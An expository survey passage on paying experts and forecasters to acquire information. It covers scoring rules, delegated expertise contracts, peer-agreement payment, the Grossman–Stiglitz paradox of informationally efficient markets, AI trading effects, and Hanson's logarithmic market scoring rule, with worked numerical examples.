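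When searching is cheap, the best contract rewards both kinds of proof equally. Each expert looks for proof of what she already believes, but searches so hard that failing to find it is strong evidence against that belief. Above a certain cost, the buyer does better to reward only one kind, even though he cares equally about both mistakes. At the point where he switches, the reward rises from 0.161 to 0.185 of the loss from a wrong decision, but the chance that he pays it falls from 73% to 45%. Experts who had collected easy rewards for the other kind of proof now have to look for something that would overturn their own opinion. When searching is more expensive still, the best reward drops sharply, and the buyer pays some experts for proof that could not have changed his mind.

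A charlatan who can't find proof earns nothing under this contract, but he also loses nothing by making up an estimate, which the buyer relies on whenever the search fails. A real expert's pay doesn't depend on her estimate either, so she has no incentive to report it honestly, and her honesty when indifferent is an assumption of the model. Adding a small payment based on a strictly proper scoring rule would not easily fix this, because when the search fails the buyer never learns the answer and so can't score her estimate.

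## Experts who also act, and findings that cannot be fully checked

Scoring rules are designed for an expert who only reports and an outcome that everybody eventually sees, but often neither condition holds. A manager may investigate and then make the decision herself, while the owner sees only how the business did. Demski and Sappington (1987), in *Delegated Expertise*, did pioneering work on agents who gather information, act on it, and are paid according to the result.

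### When rewarding results distorts the decision

Suppose the owner of a farm lives abroad and sees only the accounts. His manager can plant a crop that earns $100,000 in a wet summer and nothing in a dry one, a crop that does the reverse, or a hardy crop that earns $70,000 either way. Wet and dry summers are equally likely. The manager can study the long-range forecasts, which takes $1,100 worth of her time. Half the time they make her 90% sure whether the summer will be wet or dry, and half the time 65% sure. When she is 65% sure, the owner wants the hardy crop, because the better of the other two would earn only $65,000 on average.

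To get both the research and the right crop, he has to pay her $8,800 for a $100,000 harvest and $5,720 for a $70,000 one. If the smaller prize were less than 65% of the larger, she would gamble whenever she was 65% sure. But the smaller prize also rewards a manager who plants the hardy crop without studying. If he pays only for the top harvest, a manager who hasn't studied has to guess the weather, so a $4,000 prize is enough to make her study, but she will then gamble when she is 65% sure.

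| Contract | Farm's average earnings | Manager's average pay | Owner keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus, no research, hardy crop | $70,000 | $0 | $70,000 |
| Prizes for both harvests | $80,000 | $6,820 | $73,180 |
| Prize for the top harvest only | $77,500 | $3,100 | $74,400 |

The owner does best with the contract that leads to worse decisions, like the gambler who accepted some bad bets. The payments that make the manager study also make her gamble. According to *Investment, Rational Inattention, and Delegation* (Lindbeck and Weibull 2017), Demski and Sappington called this tension "induced moral hazard" and showed that it cannot arise when there are only two possible outcomes. If every harvest either succeeded or failed, any bonus for success would lead the manager to plant whatever was most likely to succeed, which is what the owner wants. *Principal and Expert Agent* (Malcomson 2009)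 establishes exactly when a principal gains by distorting a risk-averse agent's decisions. One benefit is that the distortion can reduce the agent's risk.

Lindbeck and Weibull study a manager, such as the head of a pension fund, who decides whether to make an investment. If she receives a salary plus share options, she loses nothing when an investment fails, so she always invests. A salary plus shares penalises failure but gives her too little reason to investigate. The best contract for a risk-neutral manager combines salary, shares and options. It pays her a salary if she doesn't invest, more if she invests well, and nothing if the investment earns the worst return. The investor can take away no more than her salary, so a heavier penalty would require a higher salary. The investor therefore relies somewhat more on bonuses, and the manager may make some investments that he would refuse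 if he knew what she knew. Lindbeck and Weibull find that hiring her is worthwhile only if she can investigate at a much lower cost than he can.

### A menu of contracts as a scoring rule

The farm owner offers a single contract, whereas in *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules* (Papireddygari and Waggoner, 2022), the agent chooses from a menu of contracts after her research and before she acts. Each contract sets a nonnegative payment for every outcome. Her choice reveals how likely she thinks each outcome is, given what she has learned and what she plans to do, so the menu works as a proper scoring rule. Unlike a forecaster, she can also raise her score by changing the probabilities through her actions.

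If the agent can't affect the outcome, the cheapest menu that makes her do a given piece of research has one bet for each outcome, with prizes in inverse proportion to the prior probabilities. Suppose three candidates have chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, and $1,000 of research reveals the winner. The menu lets her back one candidate, for a prize of $1,000, $1,667 or $2,500 respectively if that candidate wins. Without the research, she expects $500 from any of the bets. With it, she expects $1,500, and the $1,000 gain just covers the cost of the research. This extends the V-shaped rule to any number of outcomes.

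In Papireddygari and Waggoner's example with actions, a television producer chooses between two scripts. Market research has a 70% chance of finding that viewers prefer shows with a woman in the lead.

| Script | Chance of a hit if viewers prefer a woman in the lead | Chance of a hit otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% |
| B | 50% | 30% |

The company wants her to do the research, then film A if viewers have this preference and B if they don't. Suppose the research costs her $10,000 and script A takes $30,000 more effort than B. The cheapest menu then lets her choose between a contract that pays $108,800 if the show is a hit and one that pays $85,500 if it flops. Her expected pay, plotted against the chance of a hit, is a V with its corner at 44%, the chance of a hit if she skips the research and films B. After research, the chance of a hit is either 80% with script A, on the right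 arm, or 30% with script B, on the left arm. On average, she is paid $78,900 for effort that costs her $31,000.

If the producer can ruin the show on purpose, a contract that pays for a flop lets her skip the research, make something unwatchable and collect $85,500. To prevent this, the company must replace that contract with a flat fee of $54,100 and raise the prize for a hit to $123,000. Her average pay is then $85,100. In general, a linear program can find the cheapest menu of contracts, which needs no more contracts than the research has possible findings.

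The same geometry identifies actions that no contract can induce. Suppose an agent needs no research and can choose among three levels of effort, which succeed 40%, 60% and 80% of the time and cost her nothing, $15,000 and $20,000. Plot each level as a point, with chance of success on the horizontal axis and cost on the vertical axis. The middle point lies above the line joining the other two. By tossing a coin between no effort and full effort, the agent can get a 60% chance of success at an average cost of $10,000, so she will never choose the middle level at $15,000. To induce full effort, the principal draws a line that touches the lower edge of the plot at the 80% point and raises it until no payment is negative. The cheapest contract found this way pays $50,000 for success and nothing for failure.

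### Paying on an early and unreliable check

A company that asks a consultant about a product's long-term profitability may have to pay her years before that profitability is known, but it can base her pay on early sales. Xia shows that when there are only two possible outcomes, a principal who uses any informative check, however weak, can induce any research he could have induced by waiting for the outcome.

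Suppose early sales are strong for 70% of products that turn out profitable and 30% of those that don't. To give the consultant the same incentive as a $1,000 prize for eventual profit, the company can pay her $1,750 if early sales are strong and charge her $750 if they are weak. She then receives, on average, $1,000 if the product will be profitable and nothing if it won't. If the percentages were 51% and 49%, the same method would work with a payment of $25,500 and a charge of $24,500.

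If the company can't charge her, the cheapest contract pays her only when her report matches the check. For example, the research might cost $1,000 and move her belief from 50% to either 20% or 80%.

| Accuracy of the check | Payment when report and check agree | Average pay |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $3,333 | $2,667 |
| 70% | $8,333 | $5,167 |
| 60% | $16,667 | $9,333 |
| 51% | $166,667 | $84,333 |

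With three or more outcomes, even a fairly accurate check may not be enough. Suppose early sales are strong for 20% of products that will fail, 50% of those that will break even and 80% of those that will succeed. For any report and any set of payments, the consultant's expected pay for a product that will break even is halfway between her expected pay for one that will fail and one that will succeed. The company therefore can't reward her for discovering that a product is certain to break even rather than equally likely to succeed or fail.

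Xia's exact condition concerns each pair of findings that the principal wants to hear about. The consultant's costs of learning determine how much more one report must pay than the other, on average, in each outcome, just as they do when payment can depend on the outcome itself. The condition requires that payments tied to the check can reproduce those differences. They always can if no outcome's set of probabilities for the check's readings is a weighted combination of the other outcomes' sets. This holds, for example, if each outcome has its own most likely reading and all the other readings are equally likely.

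All this assumes that the consultant can learn about the check only by learning about the outcome. If she could look at the early sales herself, she would study those and neglect long-term profitability.

### Paying an inspector for bad news

Sometimes the advice itself determines whether anyone can check it, even later. A buyer who turns down a house after a bad inspection never finds out whether the roof would have leaked, and if he buys it, the leak may not appear for years. *Delegated information acquisition with moral hazard* (Chade and Kovrijnykh, 2016) therefore bases an inspector's pay on her test results and on whether the client buys, but never on the quality of the house. In the model, she can be careless in her testing but can't falsify the results.

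The buyer can then motivate her only by paying for whichever result careful work makes more frequent. Suppose a careful inspection costs her $200 and gives the right result 90% of the time, while a careless one passes half of the good houses and half of the bad ones. If 30% of houses are good, a careful inspector fails 66% of all houses and a careless one fails 50%. A prize of $1,250 for each house she fails is just enough to make her careful. If 70% are good, the buyer should pay the same prize for each house she passes.

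If 45% of houses are good, careful inspectors fail 54% of them all, only four points more than careless ones, so the prize must rise to $5,000. At exactly 50%, careful and careless inspectors fail the same share, and no prize can make her careful, however much the information is worth to him. The threshold depends on what care achieves. If care only helps detect bad houses, he should always pay for bad news.

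When a buyer can have houses inspected one after another, he does better to pay the inspector nothing until he buys one. A failed inspection may then increase the payment she can expect at the end. Buying also ends the search, after which he can no longer motivate her. Chade and Kovrijnykh find that in some cases he should therefore commit to sometimes refusing a house that has passed inspection and that he would like to own.

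### Comparing experts with one another

An inspector who could falsify her results would collect the prize for bad news without looking at the house. If the outcome will never be known, a principal can compare her report with someone else's. In *Monitoring experts*, Azrieli (2021) studies a decision maker who hires several experts to answer the same yes/no question and does not learn the answer in time to base their pay on it. The cheapest contract pays an expert only when all the reports agree. Employers can pay for small online tasks this way on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk.

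In Azrieli's model, an expert who makes effort e receives the right signal with probability ½ + e, at a cost of c(e). With two experts and a prior of 50%, their honest reports agree with probability ½ + 2e₁e₂. A little more effort by the first expert raises that probability at a rate of 2e₂, so the prize must be c′(e₁)/(2e₂), where c′ is the cost of a little more effort. Therefore

average pay of the first expert = (½ + 2e₁e₂) × c′(e₁)/(2e₂).

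If payment could depend on the true answer, this would fall to (½ + e₁) × c′(e₁). Suppose c(e) is $5,000 × e², so that being right 80% of the time costs an expert $450. The table shows the payment needed to get that accuracy from her.

| Accuracy of the other expert | Prize for agreeing | Her average pay |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, or the answer becomes known | $3,000 | $2,400 |
| 80% | $5,000 | $3,400 |
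| 60% | $15,000 | $8,400 |

An expert is expensive to motivate when her colleague is careless, because her own hard work does little to make the two agree. Getting 80% accuracy from both experts therefore costs only $6,800 in total, compared with $9,333 for 80% from one and 60% from the other.

Unequal effort can be better than equal effort. Azrieli proves that two experts who are right 7/8 and 5/8 of the time are more useful for every decision than two who are each right 3/4 of the time. The optimal contract therefore typically pays identical experts different amounts.

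The scheme's main weakness is that the experts can agree without working. If both say "yes" without investigating, each is sure of the $5,000 prize, whereas an expert who works honestly earns $2,950 on average after costs. Azrieli argues that experts who can't communicate may struggle to settle on an answer, and that the truth gives them something to coordinate on. That is plausible when neither answer stands out, but much less so when everyone knows that most applications get rejected or most papers contain no serious error.

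### Forbidding the cautious choice

Judges' pay doesn't depend on their verdicts, and many advisers work for fixed salaries. If such an adviser cares about the decision itself, the principal can still motivate her to investigate by limiting the options he allows. *The Economics of Clear Advice and Extreme Options* (Szalay 2005) shows that the principal may gain by ruling out the moderate option, even when he and the adviser fully agree about what to do once the facts are known.

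Suppose a minister lets an adviser decide whether to expand a programme, leave it unchanged or close it. Expanding is the right choice with probability 3/8, leaving it unchanged with probability 1/4 and closing it with probability 3/8. The minister and the adviser each lose nothing if the adviser chooses correctly, 4 if her choice is one step away from the right one, and 16 if she expands a programme that should be closed or closes one that should be expanded. She can find out which choice is right at a personal cost c.

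| Permitted choices | Her expected loss without research | Her expected loss with research | Her gain from research |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Expand or close | 7 | 1 | 6 |

If all three choices are open, an adviser who knows nothing leaves the programme unchanged and is never more than one step wrong. Removing the option to leave it unchanged lowers her payoff by 4 if she is uninformed but only by 1 if she is informed, because an informed adviser would have used it only a quarter of the time. Her incentive to investigate therefore doubles.

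The ban is useful only when c is between 3 and 4. Below 3, the adviser investigates anyway. Above 4, the cost of the research and the occasional wrong decision together outweigh the combined benefit to her and the minister. If c is 3.5, the ban makes the minister better off by 2 and the adviser worse off by 1.5, so he would have to compensate her with a fixed payment between 1.5 and 2.

The farm owner did something similar when he stopped paying for the hardy crop. Szalay finds that when an agent responds to money, the principal should pay less for intermediate choices instead of forbidding them. He also sees the idea in trials where a judge must convict or acquit, and in departments that either reject a job candidate or fly her in, with no preliminary interview. But the minister must keep to the ban. If the adviser finds that the programme should stay as it is, both of them will want to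 lift the ban, and an adviser who expects this has no extra reason to investigate.

Ball and Gao (2024) extend the approach to an agent who prefers higher decisions than the principal does. The principal may then leave a gap in the range of permitted decisions, to make staying uninformed less attractive to the agent, and cap the range, to restrain her bias. He doesn't need the gap if the cap is low enough to exclude the decision she would favour before doing any research.

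A principal can also make his decision depend more heavily on the advice than the evidence warrants. In *Motivating Agents to Acquire Information* (2017), two advisers care about a decision, but the decision maker can't pay them or be certain how accurate their information is. The best rule makes the decision excessively sensitive to their joint reports. Like the minister's ban, this makes some decisions worse but produces better information. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues, 2022) shows that a principal can also gain by delegating to someone whose opinion differs from his own.

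## Why prices cannot reveal everything that traders pay to learn

A trader who researches a company's shares pays for the research herself and hopes to recover the cost by buying underpriced shares and selling overpriced ones. But her orders move the price, which everyone else can see for free. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, argue that a price therefore cannot reveal everything that traders pay to learn. Their paradox has five premises.

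1. Research costs money.
2. The price reveals everything that research has found.
3. Each trader takes the price as given and assumes it would be just as informative if she stopped doing research.
4. If nobody does research, the price reveals nothing.
5. When the price reveals nothing, research is worth more than it costs.

The first three premises imply that every trader who pays for research would do better to stop and learn from the price instead, so nobody pays. The last two imply that if nobody pays, some trader would gain by paying. The market therefore has no equilibrium, because whatever number of traders pay for research, including zero, at least one would gain by changing her choice.

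### A price that reveals only part of the research

Grossman and Stiglitz resolve the paradox by dropping the second premise. In their model, the price also moves for reasons other than research, so it reveals only part of what researchers know.

1. A share will pay θ + ε. A trader can learn θ by paying c, but nobody can learn ε in advance.
2. A fraction λ of traders pay. They buy more shares when θ is high, which raises the price.
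3. The number of shares available per trader varies at random, and traders who haven't paid cannot observe it.
4. Those traders know from experience how prices relate to payoffs. When they see a high price, they can't tell whether θ is high or few shares are for sale, so they raise their estimate of θ only part of the way.
5. Traders go on switching between paying and not paying until both choices are equally good.

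All traders have the exponential utility that Liu and Saona assumed, also called constant absolute risk aversion. A number a measures its strength. For such a trader, the expected utilities that Grossman and Stiglitz compare imply that

value of research = (1/2a) × ln(variance left after seeing the price / variance left after research).

Both variances are of the share's payoff. Apart from the factor 1/a, the right-hand side is what a forecaster who already knew the price would gain from the research under the logarithmic scoring rule. A trader's reward for research therefore depends only on what she couldn't already learn from the price.

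In equilibrium, the value of research equals its cost c, so

variance left after seeing the price = exp(2ac) × variance left after research.

If a is 1 and c is 0.1, the factor is exp(0.2), or about 1.22. A trader who relies on the price must face 22% more variance than one who pays, because otherwise nobody would recover the 0.1. (Strictly, the exponent should be 2aRc, where R is what a dollar in the safe asset pays back. A trader who spends c also loses the interest on it. Grossman and Stiglitz include that interest in their equation for wealth but omit it from the printed condition. The two versions agree when R is 1, as in the examples here.)

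Suppose θ and ε each have a variance of 1. Research removes the variance of θ and leaves only that of ε. If nobody did research, the price would leave the full variance of 2, and research would be worth ½ ln 2, or about 0.35. That is more than it costs, so some traders pay for it. As more of them pay, the price becomes more informative, until it leaves a variance of 1.22 and has removed 78% of the uncertainty about θ.

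The number of traders this takes depends on how much the supply of shares varies. Uninformed traders learn as much from the price as they would from a report of θ with a random error. The standard deviation of that error is a × (variance of ε) × (standard deviation of supply) / λ, so the error shrinks as more traders do research. The table gives the equilibrium at several costs.

| Cost of research | Share of θ's variance that the price reveals | Traders who pay, supply varies by 0.2 | Traders who pay, supply varies by 0.1 |
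|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 96% | 97% | 48% |
| 0.05 | 89% | 58% | 29% |
| 0.10 | 78% | 38% | 19% |
| 0.20 | 51% | 20% | 10% |
| 0.30 | 18% | 9% | 5% |
| Above 0.35 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the noise in supply halves, so does the number of traders who do research. The two effects cancel exactly, so the price is no more informative than before. As long as some traders pay for research and others don't, how much the price reveals depends only on what the research costs, how good it is and how cautious the traders are.

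Better research can also reduce the share of traders who pay for it. Suppose research costs 0.1, supply varies by 0.2, and θ now accounts for 1.9 of the total variance of 2. The price then reveals about 99% of θ's variance, but only 13% of traders pay, compared with 38% before. Traders with such precise information take large positions whenever they see a gap between price and value, so a few of them are enough to close most of it.

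### What happens when the noise disappears

As the variation in supply shrinks towards zero, so does the share of informed traders in the example, but the price still reveals 78%. At zero, there is no equilibrium. If even one trader in a million pays, the price reveals θ completely, and she has wasted 0.1. If nobody pays, the first trader to do so gains about 0.25 after her costs. There is also no equilibrium when research removes all uncertainty, even if supply is noisy, because traders who face no risk respond without limit to any gap between price and value.

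Trading also dwindles before that point. In this model, traders exchange shares because they hold different beliefs. When nearly everyone is informed, or nearly everyone relies on the price, their beliefs are almost the same, so they have little reason to trade. Grossman and Stiglitz therefore expect markets with very informative prices to be thin, and a market with fixed running costs might close before its price revealed everything.

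Grossman and Stiglitz extend the argument to the number of markets. Suppose traders could also buy an option-like security that pays 1 if the share does better than expected. Its price would be a second signal of θ, and uninformed traders could use both prices to separate what the research found from the noise in supply. The reward for research would then vanish. They therefore argue that an equilibrium would never exist if opening new markets cost nothing.

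Grossman and Stiglitz challenge the efficient markets hypothesis, the claim that prices fully reflect all available information. They say they want to redefine the hypothesis, not destroy it, since prices can still reveal most of what informed traders know when research is cheap or gives very precise information. They don't ask whether more informative prices would make society better off.

### Many traders with different clues

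The informed traders in this model all learn the same fact. In 1980, Martin Hellwig studied markets in which each trader has her own imperfect clue and the price combines them. Verrecchia's *Information Acquisition in a Noisy Rational Expectations Economy* (1982) also lets traders choose how much to spend on their clues, and proves that an equilibrium exists.

In a simple version, each trader starts with a variance of 1 and can buy precision (1 divided by the variance of her clue's error) for 0.1 per unit. If a equals 1, she does best to buy until her total precision is 5. She starts with a precision of 1, so her clue and the price must supply the other 4.

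| Standard deviation of supply | Precision each trader buys | Precision she gets from the price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.56 | 2.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 3.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 3.80 |

The less noise there is, the more each trader relies on research done by others. Her own clue remains useful as long as there is some noise, because the price reflects the others' clues imperfectly. Without noise, the errors in the clues would average out in a very large market, so the price would reveal the payoff and the paradox would return. Giving traders different clues makes the model more realistic, but this reply still requires giving up the second premise.

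### Traders who know that they move the price

Hellwig called the traders in such models schizophrenic because they understand that the price contains information but ignore their own effect on it. That assumption does little harm for someone who buys ten shares, but it is unrealistic for a fund that buys a tenth of a company.

Kyle (1989), in *Informed Speculation with Imperfect Competition*, drops the third premise by letting each trader account for how her own orders move the price. Informed traders then trade less to avoid moving the price against themselves, so prices reveal less than they would if everyone took prices as given. Vives (2014), in *On the Possibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, explains that prices in Kyle's model don't become fully revealing even as noise vanishes, because informed traders trade smaller and smaller amounts.

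Jackson (1991), in *Equilibrium, Price Formation, and the Value of Private Information*, also drops the assumption that traders take prices as given, and concludes that they may pay for information even though the price fully reveals it. A trader who knows that her orders affect the price can't assume that she would face the same price if she did no research. Vives notes that the result needs specific assumptions about the market. The result shows only that full revelation and paid research are compatible in principle.

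This reply can hold in large markets, even though each trader's influence shrinks as a market grows. Vives reports a result of his with Alexander Kovalenkov in which risk-neutral traders who allow for their influence keep acquiring information as the market grows. Prices approach full revelation, although the number of informed traders grows more slowly than the market. In Lee and Kyle's (2017) *Information and Competition with Speculation and Hedging*, however, traders also want to insure themselves against risks they already hold, and strategic trading prevents the market from being both fully informative and perfectly competitive, even with infinitely many traders.

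### One buyer who informs everybody

Muendler (2005), in *The Possibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, keeps a fully revealing price but assumes a finite number of traders instead of infinitely many. If one investor buys the available piece of information, the price reveals it to everyone before they trade. Her choice determines whether the whole market knows, so she can't profit from knowing more than the others.

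She faces less risk once the news is out, but so does everybody else. Investors are then willing to pay more for the share, which lowers the return she can expect from holding it. Muendler first considers investors who only choose between a share and a safe bond. For someone who starts with the average number of shares, the benefit and the loss cancel, so she wouldn't pay anything for the information. Anyone with more or fewer shares would be worse off if it came out. Nobody buys the information, and the market settles into an equilibrium without research. The fifth premise is false in this case.

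The result changes if investors also decide how much to save. Advance news about the share then helps them plan their spending, and this benefit can exceed the loss from a higher share price. An investor who starts with X shares when the average is x gains from the news if

(X − x)² < R/(1 + R) × X².

At 5% interest, R is 1.05, so an investor gains if her initial holding is between 58% and 352% of the average. If the information is cheap enough, one such investor buys it and everybody learns it. This equilibrium violates the third premise, because the buyer knows that the price would reveal nothing if she didn't pay.

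Vives objects that Muendler's investors are schizophrenic in their own way, since they consider their effect on the price when they buy information but not when they trade. The model also doesn't determine which investor pays for the information, and each would prefer that someone else did. Because the buyer's reward comes from planning her savings, the model does little to explain why many analysts research the same company in the hope of beating the market.

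### Different needs and different attitudes to risk

The paradox also assumes that the asset is worth the same to everybody, so that a price revealing its value leaves nothing to learn. Vives drops this assumption, using the example of a central bank auction in which commercial banks bid for cash. The cash's value to each bank depends partly on conditions that affect all banks and partly on the bank's own needs, and its research gives it a single estimate that combines the two. The price can reveal the average value across all bidders, but each bank still has to find out how far its own value differs from that average.

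If 60% of the variation in banks' valuations is common to all of them, a fully informative price still leaves each bank the other 40% to research. Vives proves that traders will pay for some information if their valuations aren't too closely correlated, and that the maximum correlation falls as research becomes more expensive. Above that maximum, the paradox returns. His answer fits auctions where banks bid for cash better than most stock markets, because a share pays every owner the same dividend.

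*On the Possibility of Informationally Inefficient Markets Without Noise* (Breugem, 2026) traces the paradox to the assumption of constant absolute risk aversion. Suppose a security pays 1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. Three equally wealthy traders each think the event has a 50% chance, and then each sees an independent clue. Suppose also that they have logarithmic utility, a common alternative under which richer people take larger risks. If each trades only on her own clue, the price is the average of the three probabilities they hold after seeing the clues.

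| Traders' beliefs | Price | Probability if they pooled their clues |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 90% | 63.3% | 90% |
| 63.3%, 63.3%, 63.3% | 63.3% | 84% |

Someone who sees only the price can't tell these cases apart. With constant absolute risk aversion, the traders' odds would multiply, as they should when independent clues are pooled. The two cases would then produce different prices, and anyone could find the pooled probability by cubing the odds implied by the price.

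So the price can fail to reveal information even without noise, and research keeps some value. In a draft he marks as preliminary and incomplete, Breugem finds numerically that this remains true when three groups of traders also learn from the price. The effect may depend on the small number of groups. With thousands of independent clues, the average belief would be clearly higher when the event was going to happen than when it wasn't, so the price would again reveal almost everything.

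### Cheap machine analysis

In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, cheaper research always makes the price more informative, until every trader buys the research. Shimao (2026) argues in *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* that this may not hold when a technology lowers the cost of only one kind of research. AI can cheaply find patterns in public company reports, but it doesn't visit a supplier and discover that orders are unusually strong. If better analysis of the reports makes traders rely less on such discoveries, the price may reflect more of that analysis but less newly discovered information.

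How strongly a trader responds to a private clue depends on how much it changes her forecast, divided by the remaining risk and by her caution. Suppose her uncertainty about θ, the error in her clue, and the unpredictable part of the payoff each have a variance of 1. If an AI system's reading of the public reports halves her variance for θ, the clue changes her forecast by a third less. She also faces less risk, which encourages her to trade more, but not enough to make up the difference, so she trades a quarter less on the clue.

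In one of the markets Shimao calculates, the precision with which the price reveals private news falls from 2.47 to 2.26 when advanced AI arrives, and to 2.07 after traders retrain their systems on the new prices. In another, as advanced AI spreads, a well-equipped observer learns 13% less from the price than before, but an observer who can do only simple analysis learns 36% more, because the price reflects the results of other people's computation.

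The reward for buying better AI also falls as other traders buy it, just as the reward for research does in Grossman and Stiglitz's model. In markets where Shimao trained neural networks to forecast and trade, the value of an upgrade fell by 44%, from 0.0213 to 0.0119, as more traders adopted it. This is evidence against an arms race in which each time one trader improves, the rest have to spend more.

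These markets are simulations, but Shimao also used 58,807 quarterly observations of American companies to test whether weaker forecasters learn more from prices. He gave market data, including the share price and the latest monthly return, to two statistical models that predicted earnings. The data reduced the simpler model's squared error by 0.60% and the richer model's by 0.14%. This fits the idea that a price is less useful to someone who can already work out much of what it reveals. But both effects are small, and the comparison doesn't show whether AI trading has changed what prices reveal.

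Shimao also tested whether a more capable AI model relies less on private information. Two OpenAI language models, GPT-5.2 and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, received the same anonymous financial data for 50 company quarters, along with an invented private estimate of the next earnings surprise. When the data included past share returns, the newer model's forecast moved about 6% less in response to the private estimate than the older model's did. Other differences between the models may affect the weight they give such an estimate, and neither model had to pay for it or trade on it. The experiment supports one step in the mechanism, but it can't show whether investors with better AI would stop paying for supplier visits.

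## Free-riding and competition among forecasters

Forecasters can free-ride on a published forecast, just as traders can free-ride on a share price that reveals what others have paid to learn. Suppose the director asks a second analyst about the launch and pays her, like the first, $1,000 times her quadratic score. If the first has done her interviews and posted a forecast of 80%, the second can copy it and collect $840 on average. If the second interviewed different customers, with equally reliable results, her belief would rise to 94% or fall to 50%, and her average pay would increase by only $42. The same work would have added $90 if she had started from 50%. Interviewing the same customers again would add nothing.

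Forecasting websites usually display the crowd's current estimate, so forecasters can free-ride by copying it. On Metaculus, where volunteers forecast public events, the old points system rewarded people for answering many questions. According to Sempere's *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions*, a newcomer could reach the top 100 within a few months by entering the community's median forecast every time. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* (2019) points out that someone paid for her own accuracy should use the public estimate because it improves her own estimate, although the crowd loses some of its diversity when she does.

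The principal could hide the crowd's estimate for a while. That would make the second analyst's interviews worth $90 to her again, but if both analysts question the same customers, the principal pays twice for the same evidence.

Or he could pay the second analyst only for improving on the existing forecast, by subtracting that forecast's score from hers. Copying 80% then earns nothing, and new interviews still earn $42, because she can't affect the score he subtracts. He can also afford to raise the stakes, since he no longer pays $840 for a copy. But she must be able to lose money, because she owes $246 if she raises the forecast to 94% and the product fails.

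Subtracting the average score of the other forecasters doesn't work as well. Suppose two people say 60% and 90%, and a third copies their average of 75%. Under the logarithmic rule, she beats their average score by 0.02 if the event happens and by 0.22 if it doesn't. The average forecast always scores at least as well as the forecasters do on average under this rule, because the logarithm is concave. The Peer score on Metaculus compares forecasters with one another in this way, and Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains why the community's own Peer score is positive. The site had previously scored tournament forecasts against the community's estimate, which gives most people a negative score when the crowd is hard to beat. Metaculus found that many users thought this was demoralising and were discouraged from taking part.

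### A market that pays for improvement

Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, designed a market that pays forecasters for improving on the previous report. A sponsor posts a starting probability, which serves as the price of a bet that pays 1 if the event happens. Anyone may replace the current probability with a new one at any time. Once the outcome is known, each person receives the score of her own report minus the score of the report she replaced.

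With the logarithmic rule, somebody who moves the price from q to p receives b ln(p/q) if the event happens and b ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) if it doesn't. The sponsor chooses b, which sets the stakes. If p is her true belief, she expects

b × KL(p, q) = b × [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))].

KL(p, q), the relative entropy of p with respect to q, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. If the price is 50% and b is $100, evidence that moves her estimate to 40% or 60% is worth $2.01 to her.

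The table follows three traders in this market, one of whom copies.

| Trader | Change in price | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% to 60% | +$18.20 | −$22.30 |
| Copier | 60% to 60% | $0 | $0 |
| Third | 60% to 80% | +$28.80 | −$69.30 |
| Sponsor | | −$47.00 | +$91.60 |

Each trader in effect pays the one before her, so the sponsor's bill depends only on the first and last prices. If the first price is 50%, he can lose at most $100 × ln 2, or about $69.30, however many people trade. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, therefore describes groups as costing no more than individuals. If the sponsor starts at 90% and the traders discover the truth, he loses $32.50 on average, but $230 when the unlikely outcome occurs.

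His risk is large compared with the incentive. If the research that leads to a forecast of 40% or 60% costs $5, he must raise b to $248 to cover that cost, and he could then lose as much as $172. But if nobody does other research, he pays only $5 on average, the cost of the research. The trader must deposit $55 to cover her possible loss.

The subsidy also gives people a reason to trade. In an ordinary betting market, one trader's gain is another's loss, so a careful person should wonder what the other side knows before accepting a bet. In Hanson's market, the sponsor is willing to lose money to learn something. The market also works when only one person has information, because she can trade with the sponsor's automatic market maker instead of waiting for a partner.

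### Racing and waiting

A market scoring rule pays each trader for how much their report improves on the previous one, so the reward for evidence depends on when the trader uses it. Suppose b is $100 and two analysts can each find something out. The table gives each analyst's average gain from research, before costs, if the second sees the price that the first leaves.

| What they can find out | First to trade | Second to trade |
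|---|---|---|
| The same clue, right 80% of the time | $19.30 | $0 |
| Independent clues, each right 80% of the time | $19.30 | $12.60 |
| Whether each of two necessary conditions holds | $21.60 | $34.70 |

In the first two cases, each analyst wants to trade before the other. The sponsor gets the information early, but both may pay for the same interviews, and only the faster one recovers her cost.

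In the last case, the event happens only if two independent conditions both hold, and each has a 50% chance, so the price starts at 25%. If the first analyst finds that her condition holds, she raises the price to 50%, and the second can then settle the question. If the first condition fails, the price falls to zero and the second analyst needn't do any research. The second analyst therefore makes more money for less work by waiting. If both wait, the price reflects no research until shortly before the market closes. The delay is harmless if the sponsor needs the forecast only at the end, but it makes the price useless to someone who has to decide sooner.

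### Dividing the risk among a crowd

*The Costly Wisdom of Inattentive Crowds* (Bloedel and Segal, 2023) shows that dividing research among a large crowd doesn't solve the problem of risk aversion, even though each person then has little at stake. In its model, agents can learn anything they like about a common question, at a cost that depends on how much they reduce their uncertainty. The principal wants to buy a given amount of information as cheaply as possible and can use any scheme, including one with many rounds. If the agents don't mind risk, a prediction market gets him the information for no more than he would pay if he could watch them work. But no scheme comes close to that cost if they are risk averse, however many people share the work.

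Hanson's market helps show why adding forecasters doesn't help. With b at $100, a trader who moves the price from 50% to 60% earns $2.01 on average, and the variance of her payment is about 394. Moving it from 50% to 51% earns her 2 cents on average, with a variance of about 4, so both are roughly a hundredth as large. But it takes about a hundred of the smaller pieces of evidence to provide as much information as one of the larger, so a hundred traders together bear about as much variance as the single trader did. When stakes are small, people want compensation for risk roughly in proportion to variance, so the sponsor saves almost nothing by dividing the work.

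Bloedel and Segal's result covers every possible scheme, not only this market. They attribute the extra cost to moral hazard combined with adverse selection, which here means the principal also can't see what the agents find.

### Prizes for the best forecaster

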